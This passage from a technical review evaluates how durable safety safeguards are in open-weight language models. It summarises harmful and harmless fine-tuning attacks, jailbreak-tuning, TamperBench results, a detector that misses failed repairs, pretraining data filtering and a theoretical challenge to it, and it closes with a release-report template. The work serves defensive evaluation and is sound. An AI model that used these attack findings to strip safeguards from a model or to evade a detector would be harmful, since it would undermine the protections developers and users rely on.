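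**A test should cover a range of attack sizes.** The freeze on Llama-3.1-8B held against five harmful examples but had failed by 100. The range should also include fine-tuning on only harmless examples. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes safety training guided by probes on a model's activations. Fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations removed the safety of all four models trained this way, and one model's harmfulness score rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning.

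A test also needs a model that initially refuses harmful requests often enough for a drop to be measurable. Lee and colleagues excluded Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 because it refused only 16 to 18% of them before any attack.

**Tests should include benign prompts.** Adding a refusal direction to the damaged Qwen2.5-14B made it refuse most of the harmless prompts that Lee and colleagues tested, though the original model had refused none of them. Without those prompts, the repair would have looked complete.

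**A test of tamper resistance needs a matched control.** Against two adaptive attacks on Llama, the repair modelled on Safe LoRA did no better than shrinking the update. Against one of them, restricting the update to random directions restored refusal to 94–96%, compared with 92–94% for the repair, so the directions taken from safety training added nothing against that attack.

**A test should include what the defender can observe.** The detector meant to warn of failed top-two repairs missed most of them. The missed failures scored between 0.30 and 0.37, while harmless fine-tunes scored as high as 0.55, so a threshold low enough to catch those failures would also have flagged harmless fine-tunes. Only attackers who deliberately spread their updates were easy to detect. Their scores never fell below 0.80 across a 300-fold range of settings.

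The fifth check is of limited use for public weights because the developer can't observe what people do with their copies, so the evidence has to come from tests before release. A defence that passes all five checks can still fail against an attack that nobody has tried. Lee and colleagues drew all their harmful examples from one dataset.

### TamperBench

A reviewer also needs to compare results across defences, which TamperBench is designed to make possible. Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks on each of 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Six attacks fine-tune the model on harmful data, two fine-tune it on harmless data, and one changes its activations but not its weights. For each pair of model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings.

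The search kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a general exam, by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, an attack can produce a model that agrees to everything but is too damaged to be much use. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 59% to 18% when the search ignored ability. The search measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores replies from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they are.

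The most effective attack on each model scored above 0.74. This attack was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts. It averaged 0.84, only slightly above ordinary harmful fine-tuning, at 0.81 to 0.82. Larger models were no safer. In smaller tests, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 and Qwen3-32B reached 0.88.

One of the five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained with CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, had a worst score of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on the exam, while the undefended model scored 45%. Some of that loss came from answering in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

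Hossain and colleagues also tested whether better settings would make the defences effective. They tuned a defence called Booster against a weak attack with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, the tuning cut the harmfulness score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength attack, every version of the two defences they tuned still had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82. A developer who reported only the weak-attack result could present Booster as a success.

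These results are strong evidence against current methods of making refusal durable. They don't cover safeguards meant to keep knowledge of a subject out of a model, which Hossain and colleagues left for later work.

### Predicting fragility before an attack

Searching for the worst attack on every model is expensive, so a measurement that predicted fragility in advance would be valuable. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Skin-Deep*, propose one that uses only a model's activations and those of its base model. At each layer ℓ, they find the direction $v_\ell$ along which activations vary much more in the safety-trained model than in the base model. They then measure how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie along it, in standard deviations ($d_\ell$), and compare it with the usual refusal direction $r_\ell$. The fragility score is

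$$\mathrm{GFS} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{\ell}{L}\,|d_\ell|\,\big(1-|\cos(v_\ell, r_\ell)|\big)$$

A high score means that the two kinds of prompt separate strongly, in late layers, and along a direction unlike the refusal direction.

The researchers fine-tuned seven models on up to 200 harmless instructions. Five of them were safe before training. Gemma-2-9B had the lowest score of the five (1.32) and complied with 68% of harmful requests after training on all 200 instructions. The other four scored between 1.47 and 2.29, and each complied with 100%.

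This is weak support for the score. If the score had nothing to do with durability, the lowest-scoring of five models would still come out best by chance one time in five. The score can't rank the other four, because they all reached the maximum, and Gemma also reached 100% at some smaller training sizes. The compliance rates are also surprisingly high for harmless data. They are far above what Qi and colleagues found after similar fine-tuning, though that study used different data and judged replies differently. *Skin-Deep* describes the result as "not a calibrated forecast".

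The score also does not provide a simple rule about depth. In a separate comparison of eight models, harmful and harmless prompts were furthest apart at layer 1 of 32 in one model and at layer 31 of 32 in another. Gemma scored low largely because of the last factor in the formula, as its separating direction was closer to the refusal direction. A reviewer could use the score to decide which models to attack first, but it cannot replace the attacks themselves.

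### Pretraining data filtering

Most safeguards suppress something the model has already learned, and fine-tuning can bring it back. Filtering the pretraining data has the strongest claim to be called a deep safeguard because, if it works, the model never learns the material, so no layer stores it and no single layer needs protection.

To test the idea, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered data. Their strongest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the pretraining documents. This did not noticeably reduce the models' general ability. The researchers measured the missing knowledge with WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice biology questions that serve as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge.

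O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on relevant scientific text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, in two runs that updated all weights and two that used LoRA. The filtered models improved but remained well below the unfiltered one. They report that the filtered models were more than ten times as resistant as existing safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking.

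However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when the prompt supplied it. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the model was also fine-tuned. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering can durably remove knowledge of a whole scientific field, but not simpler tendencies such as toxicity or whether a model refuses harmful requests.

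How durable filtering appears also depends on what the test counts as recovery. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents from the pretraining data of models with up to a billion parameters. The largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical text to match the unfiltered model's loss on such text. The test in *Deep Ignorance* used 3,000 times as much data without closing the gap. The two tests used different models and subjects, but they also set different thresholds for recovery, and predicting medical prose is probably easier to learn than answering specialist questions.

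Glarou and Jaggi then strengthened the filtering. After every 50 pretraining steps, they took one step that raised the model's loss on some of the removed documents. The largest model needed 2.09 million tokens to recover, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. With RMU, which is applied after pretraining, recovery took only 150,000. The advantage grew with model size, and general performance hardly changed. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the number used in pretraining, so the attack still takes little compute by comparison.

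### A challenge to the filtering result

Rosati and colleagues tested whether the *Deep Ignorance* models resist tampering because they lack information. They changed the weights of the unfiltered and the strongly filtered model in a way that left each model's outputs the same but altered how fast it learned. Then they fine-tuned all versions on WMDP-Bio questions for 293 updates. The table gives averages over three runs, except for the median number of updates.

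| Model | Weights | Updates to reach 60% on training questions | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Original | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | Original | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | Changed to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | Changed to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Changing the filtered model's weights made it learn the training questions as fast as the original unfiltered model, which eliminated the advantage of filtering. Changing the unfiltered model's weights instead reversed the advantage, because that model then took longer to reach 60% than the original filtered model. Neither change added or removed any knowledge before the attack, so slow recovery can come from how the weights are arranged, and an attacker may be able to rearrange them with little effort.

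Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance once this is taken into account, but their experiment doesn't establish that because they did not report a sped-up version of the unfiltered model. An attacker could try to speed up either model, so the fair comparison is between the fastest version of each. On new questions, the faster filtered model was still six percentage points behind the original unfiltered one, though with only 100 questions this gap could be due to chance.

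The test also used much less training data than the original. It used 1,172 multiple-choice questions, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens of scientific text. Training on questions can teach a model patterns in how the exam is written as well as its subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, and their own tests used versions of the exam designed to reduce such shortcuts. In the smaller test, two of the four final accuracies on new questions were no higher than 46%.

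The *Deep Ignorance* team doesn't seem to have published a direct reply to the experiment by Rosati and colleagues. In an autumn post, O'Brien (2026) writes that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune them on the missing material or put it in the prompt. He adds that *Deep Ignorance* may have made filtering look too promising. The post doesn't mention the experiment, so it remains unclear how much filtering slows down a well-prepared attacker.

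### Why missing information is no guarantee

Rosati and colleagues also make a mathematical argument that doesn't depend on the *Deep Ignorance* models. It uses mutual information, which measures how much one can learn about the harmful material from a model's weights or activations. They prove that no value of mutual information, even zero, can guarantee a long recovery time.

Their simplest example concerns the order of training. The model is a single number θ, which is also its prediction, and the loss for a label y is ½(θ − y)². Training starts at θ = 0. One example is harmful, with a label Y that is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and all the others are safe, with the label 0. Each update moves θ a fraction η of the way to the current label. If k safe examples follow the harmful one, training ends at

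$$\theta = \eta(1-\eta)^k\,Y$$

An attacker then fine-tunes on the harmful example, moving θ a fraction γ of the way to Y with each update. After s updates, the loss is $(1-\gamma)^{2s}$ times its starting value. The table shows how many updates are needed to bring the loss down to 0.1, with ten training examples, η = 0.5 and γ = 0.1. In the last row, a safe example replaces the harmful one, as if a filter had removed it.

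| Harmful example | θ after training | Information about Y | Starting loss | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last of the ten | ±0.5 | 1 bit | 0.125 | 2 updates |
| First of the ten | ±0.00098 | 1 bit | 0.499 | 8 updates |
| Filtered out | 0 | 0 bits | 0.500 | 8 updates |

In the first two rows, the sign of θ gives the label exactly, so both models contain the same information. One recovers four times as fast as the other because its prediction starts closer to the harmful label. The model that was trained on the harmful example first recovers no faster than the one that was never trained on it.

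The example assumes perfect precision. A little noise or rounding could erase a value as small as 0.00098 and the information it carries. In experiments on Pythia-160M, models also tended to recover faster when the target data came later in training, but Rosati and colleagues did not measure whether the information stayed equal in those experiments.

They also construct a model whose predictions contain no information about the correct answer, but which recovers in one update. It predicts aX, where X is +1 or −1, the correct answer is X itself, and a starts at 0, so every prediction is 0 at first. One update with a step size of 1 moves a to 1, and every prediction is then correct. The input already contains the answer, so the model only has to learn to output it. A filtered language model is in a similar position if its general knowledge of biology makes the missing facts easy to learn.

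This argument limits what a developer can claim, but as Rosati and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't make filtering or unlearning useless. Either may slow an attack in practice. A developer who finds no trace of some knowledge in any layer still has to measure how quickly the model can learn it.

### A report for a release decision

Tests limited to fine-tuning miss tampering that needs no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that such tampering substantially raised harmful response rates in the models tested, including ones with safeguards meant to resist fine-tuning.

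A reviewer could ask the developer to fill in the report below. If the weights are public, the last line matters most, because the developer can't withdraw them.

| Item | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Claim | The behaviour the safeguard should prevent, and whom it should stop |
| Starting point | Harmfulness and general ability before any attack, with and without the safeguard |
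| Attacks | The types of attack, including some without training; the number of settings searched; whether the attackers knew the defence |
| Recovery time | The shortest time found, in updates and tokens, with its threshold and the same figure for the undefended model; "more than N" if no run recovered within N updates |
| Range | The largest attack the safeguard withstood and the smallest that broke it, starting with harmless fine-tuning |
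| Cost | Refusals of harmless requests, and any loss of ability |
| Control | The result of an equally large intervention in other layers or random directions |
| Warning signal | What the developer could observe after release, and how many failures it missed in tests; "none" if nobody can monitor the copies |
| Decision | Whether release would still be acceptable if an attacker removed the safeguard in the shortest time found |
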